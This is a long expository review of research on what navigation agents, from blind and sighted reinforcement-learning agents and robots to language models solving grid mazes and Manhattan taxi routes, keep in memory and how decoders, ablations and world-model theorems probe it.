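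In a further experiment, the agent also received noisy observations of irrelevant variables, which drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the estimated information in the agent's hidden state about the relevant variables rose, while the information about the irrelevant ones fell but did not disappear. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about them.

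The fall suggests that training removed some of the irrelevant information. But the estimate is only a lower bound, based on patterns that a second neural network can detect in the hidden state, so some of the information may have become harder to detect rather than disappeared. The experiment also used Q-learning, whereas the blind agent learned by a different method. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results from other methods but did not test them.

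### Discounting the future is not forgetting the past

The blind agent's discount factor of 0.99 might look like a fourth route to forgetting. It leaves about 0.37 of a reward 100 steps away, but far less of more distant ones:

- 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.08 of a reward 256 steps away
- 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 of a reward 1,000 steps away

These figures apply to future rewards, not to memories. If the agent learned 1,000 steps ago that the left branch was closed and is now back at the junction, the age of that fact does not reduce its value, because it affects rewards only a few steps away.

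In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) formally separate memory length, which is how far back an agent has to remember, from credit assignment length, which is how many steps it takes before the best action produces more reward than the alternatives. They built a T-maze in which the agent had to remember an observation for up to 1,500 steps, while the credit assignment length was only one step. Agents with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could solve the maze even when they had to remember the observation for 1,500 steps.

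Discounting affects whether an agent goes out of its way to learn something. If a fact will first be useful 1,000 steps from now, its discounted benefit is small compared with the immediate loss from a side trip. The fact also barely changes the agent's current value estimate. The training signal for storing it therefore has to come from the later choice, when the benefit is no longer discounted, and training has to carry that signal back to the step at which the agent learned the fact.

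### Why a wider range of goals demands a fuller model

In the theory described so far, an agent with a narrow goal can keep very little information about its environment. By contrast, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

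The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities do not change over time. The agent observes the state completely, has at least two actions, and always chooses the same action given the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

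The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices alone. For example, suppose a door opens with an unknown probability *p* each time the agent pushes it. The agent has to push it 100 times, but first it presses a red or a blue button. Red wins if the door opens at most *r* times, and blue wins if it opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 0, a good agent presses blue. As the experimenters raise *r*, it eventually switches to red. If it switches at about 30, *p* must be about 0.3. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

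Because the agent may be imperfect, the switch locates *p* only approximately. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a door with *p* = 0.5 and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error bound is about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. The model therefore has to be more accurate when the agent is more reliable or can pursue longer sequences of subgoals, but the agent can still leave out rare events.

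In an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the error in the recovered model fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents. If an agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, it can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the exact probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

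*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) offers a second argument for the same trend. It treats two models as equivalent if they give the same results for a chosen set of policies and value functions. As the set grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only a perfect model is left. Likewise, the agent in the maze needs only one bit for a single destination but all ten bits when any niche might come next.

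The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not cover the blind agent, which enters a new building in every episode, receives no direct information about the walls, and has only one destination. The theorem also concerns what can be learned about a single environment from an agent's policy. Much of the agent's knowledge of that environment could be in its weights rather than in a hidden state that starts blank in each episode. Wijmans and colleagues' agents, for example, memorised shortest routes in their weights when they trained in one building.

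Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the full state. The extension depends on how the goals are defined. If success depends on the true state, even an agent that observes nothing must know the probabilities to make the right first choice, but it may not need to know them if success depends only on what it observes. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false, because the proof relies on wandering at random until the goal is met. The blind agent is under such a penalty, since it loses reward for every delay.

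*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses memory more directly by treating an agent's choices as bets on what will happen. Suppose a bet on red wins 90% of the time after one history and 10% of the time after another, and a bet on blue wins whenever red loses. If the two histories are equally common and the agent's memory doesn't distinguish them, it wins only half its bets on average, whatever it does. With separate memories, it could win 90%. An agent that does almost as well as possible on such bets must therefore distinguish the two histories in memory.

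Nayebi also states that such theorems can't show that an agent must make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals". They set only a minimum for what the agent must keep, so an agent trained for a single goal could still keep a complete map. The minimum rises as the agent's goals become more varied.

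## Agents that can see: when reward alone leaves no readable map

How much an agent has to remember depends on its senses as well as its goals. A sighted agent doesn't need to remember that the left-hand wall of the hall is solid, because it can look again, but a blind agent must either remember the wall or bump into it again. If training preserves mainly what earns reward, a sighted agent's memory might hold less of a map than a blind agent's, even though the sighted agent takes in much more information about the building.

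### The depth-camera agent

Wijmans and colleagues also looked for a map in a sighted agent from their earlier work, *DD-PPO*. This agent receives its own position and heading, plus images from a depth camera, which records the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. They could not repeat the memory transplant because the sighted agent already takes nearly the shortest route, so a second agent that started with its memory would have almost no room to improve. They therefore tested only whether the floor plan could be decoded. They trained one decoder to predict an occupancy map from the agent's final hidden state, and another to predict it from the hidden state of an untrained network.

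The untrained network's memory scored slightly higher than the trained agent's (42.9% against 40.1%) on overlap, the measure used for the blind agent. But the trained agent's memory scored higher (61.8% against 53.1%) on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of walkable cells and the share of non-walkable cells that the decoder gets right.

The two measures can disagree because a decoder that marks too many cells as walkable can still have a high overlap. Suppose that 43 of 100 cells are walkable. A decoder that marks all 100 has an overlap of 43%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, since it is right about every walkable cell and wrong about all the rest. A decoder that marks 25 of the walkable cells and 20 of the others has a lower overlap, 40%, but a balanced accuracy of 62%. This second decoder has learned something about the layout, and its scores are close to those for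 the trained agent. If something similar happened in the experiment, the sighted agent's memory held some spatial information, though not much. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not convincing either way.

Only the gap between trained and untrained memory indicates what an agent learned to store. For the blind agent, training raised the overlap by 20 points, from 12.5% to 32.5%. The sighted agent's overlap was higher, at 40.1%, but it was tested in different buildings, and an untrained network scored 42.9% there. Its higher overlap therefore does not show that it had the better map.

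Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that an agent learns to build a map only when its task has no easier solution. Sight provides easier solutions that the blind agents lacked. They also suggest that the sighted agent could be keeping a sparser map. It might store only which places connect, for example that the hall leads to the kitchen and the box room leads nowhere, and use the camera for the details when it gets there. A decoder that has to fill in a grid of cells would do badly with such a memory, even if the memory held everything the agent needed to plan a route.

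### Why sight might make memory unnecessary

*Learning with a Mole* (Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues, 2023) explains in more detail how sight could make an agent less likely to build a map. In its example, an agent walks into a room, circles a square obstacle and later has to avoid walking into it. The agent could consult an internal map that it built on the way round, or it could look at the obstacle. Both methods produce the correct action, so a training signal that depends only on the action is the same for both.

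They expect training to produce agents that look rather than remember a map, for two reasons. First, the hidden state can hold far less than the agent sees, so the network learns to compress. It can discard information needed for a single step right after using it, whereas a map takes up space for as long as the agent might need it. Second, learning to use a map requires tracing an error at the obstacle back through many steps to the moments when the agent first saw that obstacle, and the signal tends to shrink at every step. Learning to look requires tracing the error back only one step.

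Bono and colleagues make this argument about behaviour cloning, in which an agent learns by copying the actions of an expert, here a program that calculates shortest paths. The same reasoning should apply to learning from reward, because reward also depends on the agent's actions. But it predicts only a preference for looking over remembering, and an agent that has to find its way out of a dead end would still benefit from remembering which exits it has tried.

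To fix this, they train the sighted agent's memory through a blind helper. The sighted agent follows a long route through a building. Every three metres, the researchers give a copy of its memory to the helper, which has to reach 20 subgoals, each three to five metres away. They discard subgoals that the helper could reach by heading almost straight for them. The helper learns by copying shortest paths, and whenever it makes a mistake, training adjusts both the helper and the sighted agent's memory. This is the main difference from the transplant in the blind-agent experiment, where the second agent's training never affected the first.

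Sighted agents trained this way, and then trained further from reward, navigated well. On a real robot in an office building, an agent that had learned both from the blind helper and by copying shortest paths succeeded in 9 of 11 episodes, while an agent trained from reward alone succeeded in 5. But a sighted agent that copied the same short trips without a blind helper succeeded in 8, so much of the improvement may have come from the extra practice.

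The simulated results are similarly close. The agent trained with eyes open succeeded in 94.2% of episodes in the ordinary simulator and 89.6% in one with added noise. The main results list 95.5% and 90.9% for training with the helper, but a separate comparison in the same paper lists those figures under two different versions of the agent, which handed the memory over in different ways. One version succeeded in 95.5% of episodes without noise and 80.7% with it, and the other in 92.8% and 90.9%. Neither version beat the eyes-open agent in both simulators.

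The helper made a larger difference to what a decoder could recover from the memory. Bono and colleagues trained decoders to draw an agent-centred map of what the agent had observed. They measured each map's overlap with the true map and checked whether it contained paths to ten places that the agent could really reach.

| How the sighted agent trained | Overlap with the true map | Places reachable on the decoded map | The same two scores with added noise |
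|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 31.0% | 37.9% | 15.8%, 18.4% |
| Copying shortest paths, including short trips with eyes open | 11.9% | 13.2% | 1.1%, 0.6% |
| Copying shortest paths, with the blind helper | 19.8% | 66.5% | 18.0%, 64.8% |

Without noise, the map from the reward-trained agent resembled the building more closely, but the map from the helper-trained agent was more useful for navigation. This is possible because overlap counts every cell equally. If a decoder wrongly fills in the few cells of the kitchen doorway, the overlap hardly changes, but the map no longer shows a path to the kitchen. A memory shaped by navigation can preserve the openings while losing the exact shape of the rooms.

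The middle row gives the most reason to doubt that good navigation implies a map. The agent that could see succeeded in 94.2% of episodes, yet the decoder could recover very little of a map from its memory. In the top row, the decoder did recover part of the layout, so reward alone can leave something readable. But the comparison has no untrained network, and the untrained depth-camera network scored well on overlap, so the 31% doesn't show how much of the layout was there because of training.

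### Wiping a robot's memory

Several of the same researchers later studied a faster robot. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) analysed 262 episodes with a physical robot in a real building. The robot learned in simulation, where its simulated motor had realistic delays and momentum. It has a colour camera, depth sensors that measure the distance to surrounding obstacles, and two running estimates of its own position. Three times a second, it chooses one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed. It is rewarded for approaching and reaching the goal, with small penalties for time and collisions. It does not learn from reward alone, because it also has an auxiliary objective of predicting where the goal is relative to its body.

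Janny and colleagues tested the robot's memory most directly by deleting it. They set the hidden state to zero at regular intervals and counted how often the robot still reached the goal. At each deletion they also moved the origin of its coordinates to its current position, because otherwise it might have lost track of what the goal's coordinates meant. The robot always succeeded without regular deletion. It succeeded 85% of the time with deletion every 30 seconds, 80% with deletion every 10 seconds, and 75% with deletion every 3 seconds. Each figure comes from at most 20 episodes, so the last three differ by only a few episodes, but the decline is what one would expect if the robot used its memory to avoid returning to places it had already tried. The researchers report that it got stuck when it could no longer do so.

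The 75% may be the more informative number, because the robot reached most of its goals while remembering only the last three seconds, or about nine decisions. The blind agent, by contrast, kept improving as its memory grew to hundreds of steps. A robot that can see the way ahead seems to need a long memory mainly when the obvious route fails.

Old memory could also do harm. In all of these runs, including the one that always succeeded, the researchers also deleted the memory once the robot came within two metres of the goal. Without that deletion, success fell to 40% because the robot tended to stop too early. Deleting the memory also reset the origin to a point close to the goal, so the benefit may come from simpler coordinates rather than from the loss of old information.

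To find out what the memory held, Janny and colleagues trained a decoder on simulated houses to draw the layout of a three-metre square around the robot. In the real building, the decoded maps matched the walls well, even around doors and glass partitions. However, the robot's sensors can detect most of such a small square at any moment, and the hidden state includes the latest readings. The errors were largest in the sensors' blind spot, as would be expected if the decoder relied more on current readings than on a stored map. A stored map should have filled in at least some of the ground the robot had just passed. An untrained network would have been a useful control here too.

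Other decoders predicted where the robot would go next. A linear decoder, which takes weighted sums of its inputs, used the hidden state alone to predict the robot's position up to 20 decisions (about six seconds) ahead, with an average error of 0.77 metres. The robot can travel about six metres in that time. The predicted paths followed some of the turns, whereas assuming that the robot would keep its current course would work fairly well only on straight stretches. A second decoder had an error of 0.44 metres, but it also received the goal and the robot's action just before the predicted moment, so it had some information about the future that the hidden state did not supply.

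In one episode, people were blocking the door the robot had chosen, so it made what amounts to an excursion. It set off on another route and looked for a way through some glass panels. It found none, and its estimate of future reward dropped below zero. When it gave up and turned back, the estimate rose sharply. It returned to the blocked door, tried a different one and reached the goal. The robot's value estimate therefore reflected the failure of a whole route, not just the effect of its next action. Its foresight was limited, though. Janny and colleagues describe a "tunnel vision" in which it tried routes that a person could have seen were blocked.

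### A forager that has to work out where it is

Unlike the blind agent, the depth-camera agent and the robot, the agent in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* is not given its own position. It lives in ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 by 96 cells, and at each step it sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, escape predators, and sleep when tired. The arena is different in every episode. Cows run out where the agent has been eating, so it has to leave and come back later.

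The reward depends on four quantities: health, food, water and energy. Each counts as +1 if it is above half its maximum and −1 if it is below, and the reward at each step is

*r* = 0.1 × (1 + health + food + water + energy)

The agent earns 0.5 when all four are above half. The paper describes the reward as positive only in that case, but its formula still gives 0.1 when two are above half and two are below. No term rewards the agent for knowing where it is or remembering where it has been.

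The agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler type of recurrent network than the LSTM, with 512 entries. The agent trained for three billion steps. In a new arena, a trained agent first travels in widening loops, much as ants do when searching for a lost nest, and later returns to food patches by fairly direct routes. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse and tended to get stuck in small loops.

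The researchers examined 7,978 returns to a patch by five agents to see what predicted the choice of patch. The agents favoured patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators, and patches they had visited more recently. The first two preferences suggest that the agents remember information about their needs as well as about space. The third is harder to interpret because the analysis did not include distance, and a recently visited patch is often close by.

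For most of these experiments, the agent also had an auxiliary objective. At every step it had to predict its own position relative to where the episode began, and training penalised the squared error with a weight of 0.025. The researchers then tried to read past and future positions from the hidden state with a linear decoder:

displacement = *A* × *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the hidden state, and *A* and *b* are numbers that the decoder learns. The decoder was trained on the first three quarters of each episode and tested on the last quarter. It could recover positions relative to the starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, but it did no better than chance on positions relative to the agent's own body.

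When the researchers removed the auxiliary objective, decoding fell to chance for both past and future. The agents' performance also dropped in large arenas but not in small ones, and their movement patterns hardly changed. The researchers conclude that reward alone had not led the agents to encode their position, and that this limited their performance in large arenas.

The first half of that conclusion needs some care, because a linear decoder can miss information that the agent's own later layers could use. The auxiliary objective trains the network to represent the agent's position in a form that a small output layer can read, and a linear decoder can probably read it too. The objective may therefore have changed the format of the information as well as the amount. The fall in performance is evidence that the amount changed, since a change of format alone should matter less to the agent,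 but an additional training signal can also help a network learn for other reasons.

The researchers also pruned the network, removing 90% of its connections during training. The decoder recovered the pruned agents' positions more accurately, even though these agents performed only about as well as the others.

The forager and the blind agent are both recurrent networks that learned by a similar method, but a decoder could recover past positions from the blind agent without any auxiliary objective. One possible reason is that the blind agent receives its positions and only has to store them, while the forager must first work out its position from a small moving window. Reward may have been enough to make the blind agent keep its positions but not to make the forager calculate them. The blind agent's decoder was also more powerful, with several layers, so the difference may not come entirely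 from the agents.

### Points, objects and landmarks

The agents so far differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what the task itself contributed. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating its effect in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* They trained some agents to reach a given point in a simulated room and others to find a given kind of object, such as a bowl. A person then steered through the rooms, exploring them fully, bumping into things on purpose and revisiting places. The researchers forced every agent to follow the same paths and recorded its hidden state, along with the hidden states of untrained networks. Their decoder used decision trees, so it was not limited to weighted sums.

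The better of the object-seeking agents found its target in only 46% of its episodes, but its memory held more information than the untrained networks' about whether nearby ground was open, where the target was, and whether it had already visited its current location. Its distance from the starting point was no easier to decode than from an untrained network. This fits the task, because the agent can search a room more efficiently if it knows where it has already looked, but it doesn't need to know how far it is from where it started.

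By contrast, the point-seeking agents, which succeeded about 90% of the time, held in memory their distance from the start and their distance and direction from the target. The decoder could also identify the open ground around them, but it could do this from untrained networks too, so training contributed little to that result.

The agents also differed in their inputs, not just their tasks. At each step, a point-seeking agent receives the distance and direction of its target, while an object-seeking agent receives only the target's name. When Dwivedi and colleagues replaced the target's distance and direction with noise, the decoder could no longer recover them. So some of what a point-seeking agent's memory contains is a copy of its latest input.

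They then disabled parts of the memory by fixing individual entries at their average value. For the object-seeking agent, disabling the ten entries most informative about whether the target was in view reduced its efficiency far more than disabling 50 at random. For a point-seeking agent, disabling the 50 entries most informative about open ground made almost no difference, although a decoder could read that information easily. Disabling the 50 most informative about distance from the start reduced its success almost to zero. But six of those 50 also encoded the distance to the target, and disabling only those six reduced its success drastically, so the agent may never have used its distance from the start.

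A decoder could also detect collisions almost perfectly from the blind agent's memory, but only poorly from that of the object-seeking agents, trained or not. An agent with a camera has less reason to record a bump, because it can see the wall. The rooms, tasks and decoders differ, but the result fits the idea that what is relevant to an agent's goal depends on its senses.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) varied the task more cleanly in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*. Their agent moves around a square arena, 2.75 metres across, with differently coloured walls. In the "guidance" task, it has to reach an unmarked spot that never moves. In the "aiming" task, it has to reach a red cylinder that moves every ten trials. They also varied whether the agent's actions were allocentric (moving or turning to a fixed compass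 direction, such as "go north") or egocentric (moving relative to its body, by going forward, turning left or turning right).

When the agent had both kinds of action available, it came to prefer allocentric actions for guidance and egocentric ones for aiming. The researchers then restricted it to one kind at a time and looked at what made each unit of the network's last hidden layer respond:

- In guidance with allocentric actions, many units responded at a particular place in the arena, whichever way the agent was facing, much as place cells do.
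- In guidance with egocentric actions, no such units appeared, although the agent learned the task nearly as well.
- In aiming with egocentric actions, most units responded when the cylinder was at a particular distance and direction from the agent's body.
- In aiming with allocentric actions, there were far fewer units of that sort, and few place-like ones either.

So the task and the available actions had to match before either code became common. The place-like code also had a practical advantage in guidance, where agents with allocentric actions coped better with starting points they hadn't trained on than agents with egocentric actions did, especially in larger arenas. Allocentric guidance suffered most when the researchers added noise to the place-like units.

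Unlike the blind agent, this network is not recurrent and has no memory of earlier steps, so its codes describe how it responds to the present view in an arena it knows from training. The experiment shows that changing the task can change how a network represents space, but it cannot show what an agent remembers about its path.

### Comparing what the agents sense, learn and store

| Agent | What it senses | What it trains for | What a decoder could read from its memory |
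|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agent, Wijmans and colleagues | Its position and heading | Reaching a point | A rough floor plan; past positions |
| Depth-camera agent, Wijmans and colleagues | Depth images, its position and heading | Reaching a point | A floor plan better than an untrained network's by one measure and worse by another |
| Robot, Janny and colleagues | Colour images, distances to obstacles, estimates of its position | Reaching a point; predicting the goal's relative position | The layout close by; its path over the next few seconds |
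| Forager, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* | The 9 by 11 cells around it, its bodily needs | Survival | No positions above chance |
| Forager with the auxiliary objective | The same | Survival; predicting its position | Positions up to 50 to 100 steps before and after |
| Object-seeker, Dwivedi and colleagues | Images, the target's name | Finding an object | Open ground ahead, the target, whether it has been here before |
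| Point-seeker, Dwivedi and colleagues | Images, the target's distance and direction | Reaching a point | Distance from the start; the target's distance and direction |

Sight alone does not explain the pattern. The robot's memory yielded a local map and the depth-camera agent's barely did, but the robot's map covered only its immediate surroundings and was not compared with one from an untrained network. The goal of reaching a point is also not enough to predict what an agent will store, since four of the seven agents have that goal and their memories differ.

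The two foragers are the only pair of rows that differ in just one respect, so the auxiliary objective is the best evidence here that what an agent is trained for affects what a decoder can read from its memory. But this is evidence about adding an objective, while the original claim was that a single objective leads an agent to forget its excursions. None of the experiments with sighted agents compared excursions with the rest of the path. Sighted agents quite possibly make too few excursions to test the claim, since the depth-camera agent goes almost straight to its goal.

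### Could they be managing without a map?

A decoder may fail to find a map because the agent has none. Govoni and Romanczuk (2024), in *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, argue that navigation researchers are too quick to assume one. They distinguish the brain's cognitive map, which tracks the animal's location and bearing, from a second system that chooses movements directly from what the animal currently perceives. This second system resembles the route strategies that O'Keefe and Nadel contrasted with maps.

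Govoni and Romanczuk show that the second kind of system can find a hidden goal in an open arena, a classic task that many researchers think requires a map. Three strategies emerged, each with advantages in different conditions, and they find parallels to these in the behaviour of rodents, insects, fish and sperm cells. They propose to explain navigation from the bottom up, starting from direct responses to what the animal sees, without assuming that it can consult a resource-intensive internal map whenever it moves.

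The agents of Vijayabaskaran and Cheng provide some evidence for this. With egocentric actions, they learned to reach an unmarked goal without developing any place-like units, apparently by memorising what to do when they saw a particular view. But these agents coped less well with new starting points than the others did, and the gap was wider in larger arenas. Responding to views can be enough in a familiar space but work much less well than a map in a larger or less familiar one.

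An open arena is also a favourable case, because the agent can see the same walls from nearly everywhere. In the flat, nothing visible from the hall shows that the box room is a dead end, so even a sighted agent has to remember it. This is consistent with the behaviour of the robot that got stuck when its memory was deleted. It could mostly rely on what it could see, but it needed a record of the routes that had failed. Such a record would help an agent avoid repeating a detour, but a decoder designed to recover a floor plan could miss it entirely.

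## Language models in mazes and on street maps

A sighted agent can look again at the wall in front of it, but not at a room it has left. A language model can often reread descriptions of both, because all the earlier text stays in its input. It may therefore need to keep a readable map even less than the depth-camera agent does.

### A grid before and after reasoning

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a map in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At each step, the model receives a text grid with one symbol per cell, showing walls, open floor, the goal and its own position. It replies with a move up, down, left or right. Nobody trained it for this task, so its goal comes from the instructions rather than from a reward. It chose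 an optimal move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids.

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or, here, single grid symbols. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Arghal and colleagues recorded the activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three after it. They trained a decoder to predict the contents of any given cell from these activations.

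The decoder correctly identified 75% of the cells before the reasoning and 60% after it. Nearly every cell is either wall or open floor, so always guessing the more common type would be right about half the time or more. A simpler decoder, limited to weighted sums, scored 39% on grids where the main one scored 76%. It could score lower than guessing because the training examples gave rare cells, such as the goal, as much weight as common ones.

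The decoder found most goals but often marked the neighbouring cells as goals too. Its single best guess was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It recovered walls less accurately. Arghal and colleagues describe the result as a coarse map that preserves approximate task-relevant cues. Walls are also relevant to the goal, since a wall between the agent and the goal can change the best move. The lower accuracy on walls is therefore not an example of the model dropping what it doesn't need.

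After the reasoning, the map was harder to decode from the model's activations, but the next move was easier to decode. A second decoder, which predicted the next ten moves all at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. It predicted runs of five or more moves better before the reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five right only 7% of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the broad layout towards the next action.

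The size of this shift depends on the decoder. With one layer instead of two, accuracy on the next move rose only from 45.5% to 50.6%. The distance to the goal also became slightly easier to estimate after the reasoning, with an average error of 2.7 steps instead of 3.2. The facts that became harder to decode included the positions of the agent and the goal, which are relevant to the task. The model no longer needed them for that step, much as the agent in the hand-counted maze needs no bits once it is in the right branch. The model would also receive the whole grid again before its next move.

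The model may not have used the map that the decoder found. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer changed the model's move in none of 456 attempts. Doing it in all the layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid's tokens or at the last token before the answer. Those places did not include the tokens just before the reasoning, which gave the best map.

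### Looking back instead of remembering

The blind agent's network has only its latest observation and its hidden state to work with. A transformer can use the whole series of observations, as long as they fit in its input:

output(now) = *G*( *o*(1), *o*(2), …, *o*(now) )

A transformer uses attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. In each layer, the current token takes in a weighted mix of information from the earlier tokens' activations, which stay unchanged. The blind agent can't recover information about the box room once its hidden state loses it. But if a transformer's input includes the walk through the box room, a later token can still retrieve that information, even when the current token's activations don't contain it.

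Failing to decode a fact from a few tokens is therefore weak evidence that a transformer has lost it. By the end of its reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B usually gives one move a probability close to 1, yet the decoder could read that move from the last three tokens only two-thirds of the time. The model had the information, but some of it was in other tokens or in a form the decoder could not use.

Models can also fail to use information in their input. Arghal and colleagues tested a version of the task in which fog hid each cell until the agent had seen it. The model received its full history of positions and moves, but it still backtracked needlessly and moved towards dead ends it had already discovered. So did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time. Their written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the current position and rarely with past moves. An observer might have concluded that the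 models had forgotten their detours, although the input still contained every step.

The same gap can exist between a model's activations and its behaviour. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that a model may build a representation from its input but be unable to use it for later predictions.

### Which facts about a room of boxes survive

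In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) asked more directly whether language models represent the whole world or only what a task needs. They used the levels of state abstraction described earlier: best actions, action values and a full model.

Their task involves a row of containers with objects in them. A prompt describes the current arrangement, the desired one and the actions taken so far, and the model has to list the remaining actions. In one example, the agent stands at a basket that holds a creature, which belongs there, and a letter, which doesn't. A crown is three containers to the right, already in its proper place. To choose the next action, the model needs only the information that it should pick up the letter. To estimate the value of its other options, it also needs the information that picking up the creature would be a mistake. It needs the crown's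 location only to predict what would happen if it went and took the crown.

Li, Cao and Cheung trained decoders for facts at each level and applied them to several model families, including Llama, Mistral and Pythia. Models that did the task reasonably well tended to keep goal-oriented facts, which concern what each action would achieve, rather than the complete arrangement. Models that performed near chance kept facts poorly at every level. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, strengthened the tendency to keep goal-oriented facts.

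This comes closer than the blind-agent experiments to testing whether the goal causes the selection, because the same model can be compared before and after it trains for the goal. But some models could not do the task until they were fine-tuned. Separating the effect of the goal from that of general competence would require fine-tuning a second copy on a task about the same boxes that needed every object's location. The team similarly predicts that training a model only to count the objects in each box need not lead it to record which objects they are.

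Their framework also explains why some earlier studies seemed to find complete world models. One such study decoded the board position in Othello, a game played with discs on a grid, from a network trained only to predict legal moves. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that the set of legal moves nearly determines the board position, so a network that kept only what its task required would appear to keep everything. To test for selectivity, a study therefore has to include facts that the task does not need.

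### Taxi routes and forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The starting points and destinations came from records of real taxi rides, and the researchers computed the routes between them. Some models trained on shortest paths, others on "noisy" shortest paths that allowed for traffic, and others on random walks. Each route is written as the starting intersection, the destination, and then a list of compass directions. The training data includes no map, and the models learn only to predict the next item in a route.

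For pairs of places it had not trained on, the shortest-path model gave the true shortest path 97% of the time. A decoder could identify the current intersection from the model's activations 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models' predictions were consistent with a single street map. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any legal way of continuing the first must also be legal for the second. On this test, where a perfect map would score 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. They also tried to draw a map from the models' routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more sensible map.

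In the final test, the experimenters forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns and letting it continue. They made sure that it could still reach the destination. These detours differ from excursions and from the detours round barriers that animal researchers study. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid when the replacements were random.

| Routes the model trained on | No turns replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
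|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the experimenters instead forced the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes to 66%. Its training routes average about 40 turns, so only about a third of routes that long would include a forced turn. One forced turn must therefore usually have been enough to make a route invalid.

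This fits the idea that a navigator keeps only what its training requires. Training on shortest paths never requires a model to recover from a wrong turn, but random walks can take any turn at any corner, so a model trained on them has to handle every turn.

### A faithful map with a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map in the activations of Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the model's position correctly at least 90% of the time. A decoder also predicted with 89% accuracy which intersection a given turn would lead to, even from intersections left out of its training. These results overturn, for the random-walk model, Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that their models were far from recovering the true map.

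The model uses these representations. In 200 tests, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection, one turn from the destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% after a random edit of the same kind and 0% without an edit.

They attribute the model's errors to it losing track of its position on the map. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, so a wrong position can override the true one when the signal for the true one is weak. This happens mostly when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. Such situations are very rare in training, but forced detours produce them often. Errors that cluster this way differ from the random errors in Vafa and colleagues' comparison, which may be why the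 two maps looked so different.

When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position, the share of rides that reached the destination despite forced detours rose from 63% to 72%. That supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns, so a model that confuses two of them will often still make a legal turn. Beckmann and colleagues note that Vafa and a partly different team found the same kind of grouping in 2025 and criticised it as a bias towards what is allowed next. The newer results show that such a bias can exist alongside a detailed map.

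To compute its current position, the random-walk model looks back at the positions it computed at earlier tokens. When the researchers removed these, their ability to decode the current position on rides of about 30 turns fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they left only the last six positions in place, it was 91.7%. Removing information about the past turns made almost no difference. The model therefore updates a recent position by the latest turn, as in path integration, rather than retracing the whole ride at each step. Unlike the blind agent, which overwrites its hidden state, the transformer keeps its earlier estimates and can use them to correct a mistake.

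For the models that trained on shortest paths, the newer analysis largely agrees with the older one:

| What Beckmann and colleagues measured | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
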